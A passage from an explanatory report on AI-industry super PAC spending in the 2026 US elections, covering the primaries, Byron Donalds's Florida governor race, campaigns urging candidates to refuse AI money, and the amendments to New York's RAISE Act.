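The exemption for small developers is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to shut out startups, but a weaker one to the claim that it wants an advantage over its large rivals, because a rule can cost Anthropic money and still cost them more. However, a power to block new models would put Anthropic's own business at risk, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for it. As with Andreessen Horowitz, the company's financial interest and its stated reasons both support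 some of the same policies, and the donations alone can't show which mattered more.

Some politicians treated all of this spending as AI money, whatever its aims. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, won her primary although her opponent attacked her over Public First's support. Saikat Chakrabarti made a similar criticism of Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, in the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. The youth group Voters of Tomorrow, which joined the campaign against Leading the Future, warned that elections could become "proxy wars between AI companies".

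### What voters thought of AI money

Politico's April 2026 poll is the closest thing to a direct measure. In hypothetical contests, respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. The polling firm, also named Public First, has no link to Carson's network.

This result doesn't show that voters reject AI money itself. The question told respondents what each group wanted, and both candidates had a group behind them, so people who favored regulation could have picked the candidate whose backers agreed with them. A fairer test of the money's effect would compare two candidates with the same views on AI, only one of whom had the industry's support.

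Only 9 percent of poll respondents had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. When Politico asked which industry's groups were spending the most on the midterms, the most common answer was oil and gas, at 29 percent. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many people don't judge outside money until they learn where it comes from.

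Distrust of political money in general was widespread. Politico's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one big election issue* (2026) reported that 72 percent of Americans said there was too much money in politics, and 5 percent disagreed. Majorities in both parties described special-interest spending as a type of corruption that the law should restrict, rather than free speech deserving protection. Because respondents had to choose between these two strong positions, the majorities may include some people who wanted only modest limits.

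Given these findings, an obvious strategy for the network's opponents was to make its name known. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Politico that his party's best approach was to "make their spending an issue".

### The campaign to refuse the money

In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, a technology watchdog, and 13 other advocacy groups wrote to Democratic members of Congress, including Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam, asking them to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The letter, which the Tech Oversight Project published as *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), made the donors' support for Trump a central argument, which was likely to worry Democrats more than a dispute about preemption.

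Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch in June, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates the network supports or opposes, and that in August Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged other Democrats to reject the network's support. By October 1, Casar was saying that the effort to make that support "as toxic as AIPAC" was having an effect (Common Dreams, *'Stand With the People'*, 2026).

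The broadest effort was the Bleeding the Future pledge. Its organizers came from QuitGPT, which had urged people to stop using ChatGPT because of the political activities of OpenAI's leaders. They assembled a coalition of more than 50 organizations, including the climate group Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible and End Citizens United. Politicians who signed included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Casar, Representative Pat Ryan of New York, and House candidates Tom Perriello in Virginia and Angela Gonzales-Torres in California.

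A candidate whom the network was unlikely to help had little to lose by signing the pledge, and could use it against an opponent. Gonzales-Torres, who was challenging Gomez, one of the Democrats named in the April letter, said in her statement that any official who accepted the network's money had "sided with those profiting off our pain".

Some of the campaign's material was inaccurate. Action Network's petition *No AI money in politics* described a "$200million" super PAC created by OpenAI, Palantir and venture capital executives. Leading the Future's network had claimed far less in April, and neither company appears among the super PACs' disclosed donors.

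Candidates also can't fully keep the pledge, because a super PAC spends independently of them. They usually have no money to return and can't stop the ads. They can only criticize the spending and refuse legal forms of cooperation, such as answering the network's questionnaires.

*How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off* (Kalra, 2026) found that some swing-district candidates who had made a similar pledge, to refuse corporate PAC money, still benefited from it. In the New York primary, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he took no money from AI PACs, while Ron Conway, an investor who had funded Think Big, donated directly to his campaign.

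Hoyle made the clearest attempt by a candidate to reject the network's support, in May before her Oregon primary, but the attempt didn't last. After the network endorsed her, she told Transformer that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesperson, Edward Walrod, said she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it only when the network announced it.

Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment, and Hoyle's office changed its position. After several revisions, her statement said the network had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation" and that she would not ignore the industry. Walrod added that the endorsement followed a questionnaire Hoyle completed for Build American AI.

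Walrod also said that the campaign had received nothing from Leading the Future, so there were "no finances to necessarily reject". This was correct about donations to the campaign, but Think Big had already reported spending $292,419 on ads supporting Hoyle. Walrod said the office knew of no such spending, and Transformer acknowledged that Hoyle's team might not have realized Think Big belonged to the same network.

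The network had endorsed two other Democrats at the same time, Ritchie Torres of New York and Rob Menendez of New Jersey. Torres's spokesperson did not answer specific questions about the support, and Menendez's office did not respond.

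## The congressional primaries of 2026

By late October 2026, the Leading the Future network had spent about $27.4 million on congressional primaries. It spent about $8.2 million of that on ads against Alex Bores in New York's 12th District, and the other $19 million or so supporting candidates elsewhere, mostly in seats that their party was almost certain to win in November.

### Texas and North Carolina

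The first primaries took place on March 3. Retirements and a new Republican map had left Texas with many open House seats, and American Mission, the network's super PAC for Republicans, concentrated on those. It spent the most in Texas on the lawyer Chris Gober, $747,550 according to Transformer's *TX House District 10 Primary*. That was nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf, The Texas Tribune reported. Gober faced nine opponents, according to Ballotpedia's *Chris Gober (R) defeated Jessica Karlsruher (R), Scott MacLeod (R)*, and won the majority needed to avoid a runoff in Texas. Michael McCaul, the retiring congressman, had also endorsed him in January.

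Jessica Steinmann, a former Justice Department official, won the primary in the 8th District with about $511,000 from American Mission and an endorsement from President Trump. In North Carolina's 1st District, Laurie Buckhout won a crowded primary with about $500,000. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted all three districts as Republican seats that would send "pro-OpenAI lawmakers" to Congress. Buckhout's district was less certain because a Democrat, Don Davis, still held it. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026) called it a swing district.

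The network waited until after the March primary to spend on Tom Sell, a businessman running for an open seat based in Lubbock. Sell took 40 percent in March, more than double any opponent's share. American Mission then spent $579,000 on the runoff, which he won 66 percent to 34. The network also spent almost $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, who became the nominee in another Texas district when the second-place candidate withdrew.

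### Illinois

Think Big, the Democratic super PAC, backed two former members of Congress running for open, heavily Democratic seats around Chicago. Melissa Bean had worked in banking for over a decade since leaving the House. Jesse Jackson Jr. had resigned in 2012 during an investigation into misuse of campaign funds, then pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison (The American Prospect, 2026).

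The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that Think Big initially reported $555,568.06 in digital advertising for each of Bean and Jackson, on February 13. Its final totals were $1,138,421 for Bean and $1,430,036 for Jackson, according to Citation Needed's *Illinois*. Bean won her primary, and Jackson finished second in his to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner.

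Miller had much more outside support than Jackson. By March 11, the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had spent $4.4 million supporting Miller, about three times what Think Big had spent supporting Jackson, according to figures in Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026).

Public First's Democratic super PAC amended its reported spending against Jackson to zero on March 7, ten days before the vote, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Transformer's page on the race, *IL House District 02 Primary*, also shows no AI money against him. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported the spending as about $1 million in negative campaigning, which would have made this a second fight between the two AI networks.

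### Georgia, Kentucky and the later primaries

In April, the network promised $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, all running in reliably Republican House districts. Trump had endorsed Flint and McGowan but had not taken a side in Kingston's race, Fox News reported. The network spent the most on Kingston, $960,428, and he won his primary outright on May 19. He also had the advantage that his father, Jack, had represented the same part of Georgia in Congress for more than 20 years.

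Three other candidates the network supported won that day: Houston Gaines in Georgia, Val Hoyle in Oregon and Andy Barr, who was running for the Senate in Kentucky. American Mission had also spent $686,579 on Clay Fuller in Georgia's 14th District. Citation Needed's *Georgia* lists this spending under the Republican primary, but it occurred in March and April, during a special election runoff.

Apart from Fuller's race, these were the network's ten largest bets outside New York's 12th District in contests that ended by June 30.

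| Candidate | Race | Spending | Opponent | Competitive primary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | $1,430,036 | Donna Miller | Yes, open seat | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | $1,138,421 | A left-wing rival | Yes, open seat | Won |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st | $1.13 million | Other Democrats | Unclear | Won |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th | $1.12 million | Challengers to an incumbent | Unclear | Won |
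| Jim Kingston (R) | Georgia 1st | $960,428 | Several Republicans | Open seat, but no runoff | Won |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | $877,000 | Al Olszewski | No, 30-point margin | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | $747,550 | Nine Republicans | Open seat, but no runoff | Won |
| Andy Barr (R) | Kentucky Senate | $676,000 | Daniel Cameron | No, 36-point margin | Won |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana Senate | $667,000 | One Republican in a runoff | Yes, went to a runoff | Won |
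| Rob Menendez (D) | New Jersey 8th | $638,280 | Challengers to an incumbent | Unclear | Won |

All the sums come from FEC filings. For the Democrats, they are totals from Citation Needed and from Transformer, the latter as of December 1, 2026. The sums for Kingston and Gober are totals for their primaries. Barr's figure dates from May 11, Flint's from May 25 and Letlow's from June 25.

The figure for Flint is uncertain because a later count of the filings gives only $590,000. The difference of $287,000 is almost exactly what American Mission reported in June for Kurt Alme, a Republican Senate candidate in the same state. The super PAC may have first reported its spending for Alme under Flint's name.

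Citation Needed's *Elections* lists the sitting senator, Bill Cassidy, as defeated in the Republican primary. American Mission's first reported spending for Letlow came in mid-June, for the runoff, when Cassidy was already out, so her win is not evidence that the group helped unseat him.

In states that voted later in the summer, the network spent the most to support Amanda McKinney, a Republican in Washington State (about $779,000); Daniel Koh, a Massachusetts Democrat ($705,313); and Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona ($616,448).

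### Advertisements that left out AI

Before the first primaries, NBC News found no reference to AI in either network's ads. The Texas Tribune reported in April that most of the super PACs' ads still did not mention it explicitly. In June, News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) said that both networks had "largely shied away" from the subject, with the Manhattan race as the main exception. Neither of the later reports gives an exact count of the ads that mentioned AI.

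The ads used messages that were already popular with each party's voters. In Texas, American Mission promoted Gober's loyalty to Trump and said Steinmann would support the police, make life more affordable and "promote and advance American innovation". In Illinois, Think Big praised Bean and Jackson for voting for the Affordable Care Act. Its Oregon ad said, "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down."

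Spending was standardized too. Bean, Jackson, Menendez and Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman, each got a digital package of about $556,000, although their four districts were very different. American Mission spent the same amount on media for Feely. This suggests that each endorsement came with a set sum, rather than one based on how much help the candidate needed.

A super PAC that wants to change AI law has reason to advertise on other issues. It can find out a candidate's views on AI before it buys any ads, so the ads only need to persuade voters to elect the candidate. Polls showed that most voters were skeptical of AI and opposed to data centers nearby, and an ad that praised a candidate for wanting to override state AI laws might have helped the opponent. Trump was a much safer topic in a Republican primary. In June, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional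 TV Airings* (2026) found that over 70 percent of ads for Republican candidates for Congress mentioned the president.

Public First also ran advertising on subjects other than AI. Its ad for Valerie Foushee in North Carolina was about immigration raids and holding Trump accountable, while a dispute over a new data center was dividing her district. Brad Carson told NBC News that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worried more about the cost of living and corruption. Jesse Hunt called the AI debate "still in its infancy" and said Leading the Future looked for the "most pro-innovation candidates" by using a questionnaire and checking their statements and records. His comments do not explain why the network left AI out of its ads for them.

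Critics saw the silence as concealment. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment". The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?* objected most to the ads for Bean, which said she had challenged Wall Street banks and championed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The magazine noted that people had once called her "Wall Street's favorite Democrat".

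Bean's record supports that objection in a way that is relevant to AI. When the House wrote the bill creating the bureau in 2009, she fought to let federal regulators override stricter state laws on national banks. Voters would have learned more about why Think Big wanted her back in Congress from an ad about that fight. The objection is weaker for Gober because nobody disputes that he is a Trump conservative, so his ad was accurate and left out only its sponsor's motive.

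### What the candidates had said about AI law

Few of the new candidates had said much in public about preemption. Steinmann's website called for fewer regulations so that the United States could dominate AI. Yarbrough's website listed beating China on AI as a priority, and he wanted easier permits for fossil fuel companies to help power AI. Bean's website described AI as a "powerful tool", according to WBEZ, Chicago's public radio station. Reporters described these websites after the network had started spending, so their accounts don't prove that the candidates held these positions beforehand.

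The sitting members of Congress had clearer records, which varied widely. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, fits the network's stated aims best. American Mission reported spending $260,000 to support him in late May, ten days before he released the draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws. He must have been working on the bill already, so the group was rewarding a position he already held. Hoyle, by contrast, had attacked the attempt to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill. Yvette Clarke of New York, who received $289,695 in support, had sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the harms of automated decision systems.

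Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" instead of changing anyone's mind. That describes the Republicans the network backed fairly well. Among Democrats, it seems to have been willing to back candidates who disagreed with it about state laws but might still vote for a federal one. Most of these Democrats were incumbents in safe seats, whose goodwill would be useful whatever the next bill contained.

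### Where Public First spent

The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, according to Sledge. Public First therefore spent about $10 million outside Manhattan, roughly half what Leading the Future's network spent on other races.

Public First's largest expenditures included over $1.6 million for Foushee, $1.49 million for Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, and more than $950,000 for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah. Maloy's opponent, Phil Lyman, doubted that the spending for her had much to do with AI. Chris Stewart, who co-founded Public First, held the seat before Maloy, and Lyman told News Times that everything the group did "feels very coordinated".

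Public First also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a separate super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti in San Francisco. Some of Public First's influence therefore does not appear under its own name.

Outside Manhattan, the two networks mostly avoided each other's races, and in Oklahoma both supported Kevin Hern, the favorite for the Republican Senate nomination. By mid-June, Public First's Republican super PAC had spent $808,000 supporting him, and American Mission had spent $221,000.

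A candidate's backer also did not reliably indicate the candidate's position on preemption. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, won her runoff after Public First's super PAC spent $636,325 for her and $98,042 against her opponent, according to Transformer's *TX House District 09 Primary*. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform AI rules across the country and would help turn Trump's framework into law, positions close to Leading the Future's program. Public First also supported Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place.

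### Did the money decide any races?

According to CNBC, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by July 9, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one (Jackson) had lost and two had not yet had theirs. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. Both records mostly reflect careful selection. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that AI super PACs usually support incumbents. Most of Think Big's candidates were incumbents, but American Mission put much of its money into open seats, where it picked people who already had a lead or Trump's endorsement.

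Losing candidates often attributed more influence to the money. "I got crushed," said Olszewski, who told News Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with $877,000 in ads. The ads surely helped Flint, but Flint also had Trump's endorsement and won by 30 points, so the ads could have mattered a good deal without changing the winner. The same is true for Barr and Sell.

The ads are more likely to have helped Gober and Kingston. Both ran for open seats, and American Mission paid for a large part of Gober's advertising. But each avoided a runoff in a contested field, which suggests that they were already strong, and each had help from a well-known former or retiring congressman. The Illinois races come closest to a controlled comparison, because Think Big bought the same initial advertising package for two former members of Congress on the same day. One won, but the other had a criminal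 record, faced far more outside money, and lost. The results are therefore weak evidence of the ads' effect, showing only that about $1.4 million was not enough to overcome both disadvantages.

Public First probably has the strongest claim to have decided a primary outside New York. Axios reported that Foushee led by little more than 1,000 votes after $1.6 million in support. In a race that close, the ads could have made the difference, but so could almost anything else.

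Political scientists disagreed about whether the winners would vote as their backers hoped. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley told The Texas Tribune that the money would "absolutely" influence decisions on AI policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expected lawmakers at least to listen to the industry, and perhaps to fear angering it, even if it had never spent on their races. Roberts was more doubtful about the newcomers' influence. He said that super PAC money can't buy a place in the congressional hierarchy, and that a first-term member's influence on AI law would depend on committee assignments and on which party won the House.

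## The $5 million for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race

In February, the network announced that it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from Naples, become governor of Florida. It spent more on him than on any other candidate in the 2026 primaries except Alex Bores. It did not spend more than $1.43 million on any candidate it supported in a congressional primary.

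Until Congress passes a federal AI law, governors sign or veto the state laws that the network wants Congress to override. In Florida, the push for such laws came from Ron DeSantis, a Republican governor who could not run again because of term limits. *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Insurance Journal, pointed out that the next governor would have to choose between DeSantis's position on AI regulation and President Trump's. If Florida, a large Republican state, wrote its own AI rules, the industry could no longer present state regulation as a project of California and New York, and Florida's Republicans in Congress might hesitate to override their own state's laws.

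The network's public explanation was vaguer. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said Donalds "understands that Florida's future depends on embracing American innovation".

### DeSantis, the White House and the AI Bill of Rights

In December 2025, DeSantis proposed what he called an AI Bill of Rights, which included parental controls on children's use of chatbots and limits on using a person's name or likeness in AI-generated material. Trump, who was about to sign his order against state AI laws, complained that no company could "get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something". DeSantis answered on X that an executive order couldn't preempt a state legislature. He conceded that Congress could, but said it had only tried to stop the states from doing anything for ten years. WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Tampa, quoted him calling this an "AI amnesty".

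In a later post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*, DeSantis objected to preemption "without enacting a sensible federal framework". Many Democrats in Congress also made such a framework a condition for preemption.

The Florida Senate passed the bill in the first week of March 2026, but it never reached the House floor. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The White House had opposed both Florida's bill and one in Utah, which also failed. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocacy group in Utah, blamed a White House "attack memo" for the Utah bill's defeat. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told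 The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the administration was sending "a warning to the rest of the country".

Leading the Future sent its first money to Florida on March 4, the same week that the Senate passed the bill and Perez blocked it. The White House's opposition is enough to explain Perez's decision without the spending, despite the suggestive timing. The network had announced its plans about a month earlier, and the money paid for ads in the governor's race.

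The legislature did act on the separate issue of data centers. A 2026 measure aims to keep them from raising residents' utility bills, but local disputes continued. On March 24, commissioners in rural DeSoto County approved a data center outside the town of Arcadia over the objections of residents, some of whom worried about how much water it would need.

### American Mission Florida

Candidates for governor run under state law, so committees supporting them report to Florida's Division of Elections, not the FEC. The network set up a new committee for the race, American Mission Florida, which registered with the state in February. WUSF's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026), a story by the nonprofit newsroom Suncoast Searchlight, found that the committee had listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its main address. Its chairman was Bill Furst, Sarasota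 County's elected property appraiser. Furst's ethics disclosures showed no close ties to the AI industry, and he did not respond to questions about why he had taken the job.

Florida limits what a person or company may give to a candidate's campaign but not what they may give to a political committee. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Suncoast Searchlight that committees often pass money among themselves to hide who is paying, which Jewett called "a form of political money laundering". But as of April, American Mission Florida had received only one contribution, $3 million from Leading the Future, which lists its own donors in its FEC reports. A voter could therefore trace a Donalds ad to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans by checking one state database and one federal one.

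The whole $5 million is harder to find. American Mission Florida spent $2 million on pro-Donalds ads in March, according to a count by the news site Florida Politics that Suncoast Searchlight cited. Television stations' filings with the Federal Communications Commission show some of the individual purchases, including about $63,000 to WFLA in Tampa for 15-second ads over roughly a month and a similar sum to the station for 30-second ads. In mid-August the tracking firm AdImpact still put the network's total for Donalds at "more than $2 million".

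The network had not yet sent the remaining $2 million of the commitment to its Florida committee. The parent super PAC probably didn't send it in the spring, because its transfers to Think Big and American Mission accounted for nearly all of the drop in its balance then. Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) reported that Leading the Future did not reply when WUSF asked about the rest in July.

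The Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026) reported in June that Donalds had "received at least $5 million" from Leading the Future. Only $3 million was traceable, and that money went to the network's own committee, not to Donalds.

Donalds hardly needed the $5 million. *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that his campaign account and political committee had a combined $65.8 million on hand on June 1. The sum was more significant for the network, equaling about a fifth of what it had spent on races for Congress. OpenSecrets counted $23.5 million in federal spending by the network up to June, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio.

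The ads, aimed at Republicans, highlighted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and did not mention AI. American Mission's ads in Texas had similarly promoted Chris Gober's loyalty to the president.

### What Donalds said about state AI law

Before the summer, Donalds looked like a firmer ally of the network than he was. He supported building more data centers and said "Florida should lead" on AI. According to Insurance Journal, he endorsed a light-touch federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires. He had also signed a pledge from the conservative parents' group Moms for Liberty calling for strict guardrails on AI in schools, but that was compatible with wanting Congress to override laws on how companies build AI.

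On June 1, in Miami, a reporter asked Donalds where he disagreed with Trump. He cited a "slight disagreement" on AI policy and said that "the states do need to lead" in setting rules. He wanted Florida to be able to protect people's names, images and likenesses from AI-generated content. Of DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights he said, "We're gonna look at that policy again next year." The Latin Times noted that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI the same day, accusing the company of hiding the risks of ChatGPT. The lawsuit made it a bad time for a Florida Republican to seem close to OpenAI, whose president was one of the network's main donors.

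His reasons left him room to change his position. He told reporters that it was "so difficult getting good policy through" Congress, and the Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* quotes him complaining about the Senate in particular. That is a reason not to wait for a federal law rather than a reason to oppose one, and Donalds added that he didn't want to see "California leading the way". A governor with these views could sign DeSantis's bill in 2027 and still welcome a federal law that replaced it.

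His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, took a position closer to the industry's. On August 8 she said on Fox Business that Washington should "get out of the way" so that AI companies could expand quickly.

### The attacks over data centers

Donalds's Republican rivals criticized him more over data centers than over his donors. Paul Renner, a former speaker of the Florida House, accused him of "racing to turn Florida into the epicenter of AI infrastructure at any cost". An account linked to the campaign of Jay Collins, DeSantis's lieutenant governor, shared a video that Action News Jax reported was AI-generated. It showed a future Florida under Donalds overrun by data centers and marijuana dispensaries, with Collins arriving in a Captain America costume to save it.

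Donalds replied with his own advertisement, telling developers that they "won't build data centers, period" unless they protected Floridians and their finances. His position on data centers had hardened since the spring, but he remained mostly ambiguous on preemption. His communications director, Gates McGavick, said of the money that Donalds "answers to no one but the people of Florida".

If the network had hoped its $5 million would secure a reliable opponent of state regulation, it was getting poor value by July. But even after he shifted, Donalds was more favorable to the industry than the other candidates. Renner and Collins were campaigning against data centers, and David Jolly, the eventual Democratic nominee, proposed a one-year moratorium on new ones.

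### Public First backs him too

In mid-July, Public First Action also began to advertise for Donalds, and within a month it had spent more than $2 million. Its ad did mention AI, praising him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" in protecting children from the technology's harms. Chris Stewart, who runs Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal that states should have a role". Leading the Future had chosen him as a friend of innovation, and Donalds had made statements that supported each network's view of him.

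By August the two networks were among the biggest spenders in the race, ahead of Donalds's Republican opponents. Jewett saw the spending as a familiar tactic among interest groups, which give to the likely winner to gain access later. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, said the rival networks "agree money gets you in the room", whatever their differences over AI policy.

This spending makes more sense as an attempt to gain access to Donalds than as an attempt to persuade voters. Public First entered the primary a month before the vote, when Donalds was almost certain to win, and it had no rival candidate to defeat. It may have feared that Leading the Future would otherwise be the only AI group to which the next governor felt grateful. That would be a sensible worry, but it would also mean that Public First spent money because Leading the Future had.

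### The polls and the August primary

Donalds was far ahead before the network bought its first ad. The Republican polling firm Fabrizio, Lee & Associates polled the primary in January and again around the start of May, after the March and April advertising. The January figures below are calculated from the May results and the changes since January, both reported in Costeines's *Fabrizio, Lee & Associates Poll* (2026). The last column combines election-night figures from Central Florida Public Media's *Donalds claims GOP primary victory in gubernatorial race* (2026) and Around Osceola's *Donalds, Jolly win Governor primaries* (2026).

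| Percent | January poll | May poll | August 18 primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Donalds | 45 | 54 | 47.8 |
| Jay Collins | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| James Fishback | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The nine-point rise between the polls is larger than their margins of error would easily explain, and the network's ads may have contributed to it. The ads' message, that Trump had endorsed Donalds, was well chosen. In another poll, by Ryan Tyson, who had worked to elect DeSantis, the share of undecided Republicans fell from 44 percent to 28 percent once respondents learned of the endorsement, the Miami Herald reported. But Donalds's own campaign had far more money to spread the same news.

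Even if the ads produced the whole increase, Donalds already led by 39 points before it. The increase also didn't last. Donalds got a smaller share on primary day than in the May poll, even though 28 percent of Republicans were undecided in May, while Collins's share more than tripled. Both AI networks advertised for Donalds for part of that time, and his rivals attacked him over data centers. The figures can't separate these effects, and the May poll may have been too favorable to him. The figures give no sign that the AI money decided the nomination.

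### The November result

The general election was much closer than the primary. Donalds beat Jolly by 50.0 percent to 48.7 and became Florida's first Black governor. He led by about 108,000 votes out of 8.3 million in the unofficial count the next day (WFTV, *Florida election results by county*, 2026). Trump had won the state by 13 points two years earlier. The last *New York Times* and Siena University poll, taken from October 19 to 25, had Donalds ahead 48 to 44 (Cameron and Commander, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*, 2026).

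The margin was 1.3 points, so many things could have changed the outcome, but the network's money is one of the less likely ones. Its known advertising ran before the primary, and *Florida stays red* (Payne, 2026) reported that Donalds outraised Jolly by more than $150 million. Even if the network had spent the full $5 million, that would have been little more than 3 percent of Donalds's advantage.

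AI as an issue may have hurt Donalds more than the industry's ads helped him. Cameron and Commander describe data centers as one of the main issues of the race. By the fall, Donalds was saying that local people should decide whether to accept a data center and that developers should cover the utility costs. But voters were also unhappy with Trump and the cost of living, and Jolly called Donalds "Donald Trump's guy". No published result separates the effect of data centers from the effects of these other issues.

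The 2027 legislative session will be the first real test of the network's decision to back Donalds. He has promised to revisit the AI Bill of Rights, and Perez, who blocked it, is no longer speaker.

### Other state offices

Most of the network's publicly recorded spending on state offices has been in Florida. Leading the Future sent $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter of 2026, and American Mission Florida was the only state-level committee among them. Meta's super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, aimed to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, according to Futurism, or 13 times the Donalds commitment.

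The network turned to the states again on August 31, when Build American AI announced a campaign in favor of data centers. The campaign started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and was to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash. That was more than the parent super PAC had held at the end of June, and it probably includes much of the money the network had announced but its super PACs had never reported. A new super PAC, Building the Future, launched with the campaign. It could support or oppose candidates for state and federal office, though at first it said it would concentrate on issues.

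This money will be harder for outsiders to trace than the Florida money. Each state keeps its own election spending records, and no single database combines them as the FEC's does for congressional races. Florida's records made the money traceable because they identified Leading the Future as the source. If Build American AI pays a state committee instead, the records will identify the nonprofit but not its donors.

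## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores had held elected office for less than three years when the network named him its first opponent. He grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side and has represented part of it in the State Assembly since January 2023. Before that he earned a master's degree in computer science and spent five years at the data analysis company Palantir. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for Jerrold Nadler's House seat. By then he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had gotten the RAISE Act through both houses of the legislature, and it needed only Governor Kathy Hochul's signature.

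### The RAISE Act as passed and as signed

The bill that passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also applied to models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make through "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one.

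Developers would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and report serious incidents. The strictest clause forbade them to release a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* defines this as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Such harm could result, for example, from a model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing crimes without meaningful human involvement.

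Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and proposed replacing it with California's SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors refused at first. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they won back some provisions before she signed on December 19. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed, and companies would have to report incidents they reasonably believed had happened, not only those they had confirmed. Bores said the deal proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

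| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides who has the heaviest duties | Spending on computing | Annual revenue of $500 million or more |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
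| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The older fines come from Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*, and most of the right-hand column comes from DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

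The loss of the ban mattered more than the smaller fines. The first version would have let the state go to court over a release it considered too dangerous. The second requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover certain subjects, such as when the company would consider a model's abilities dangerous, but the company decides what to say about them, so a developer that sets lax limits and keeps to them has probably complied.

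The switch from computing costs to revenue also helped some companies. An AI startup can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it earns much. City & State notes that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. But any developer of a frontier model available in New York must still report incidents and publish basic information about the model, whatever its revenue.

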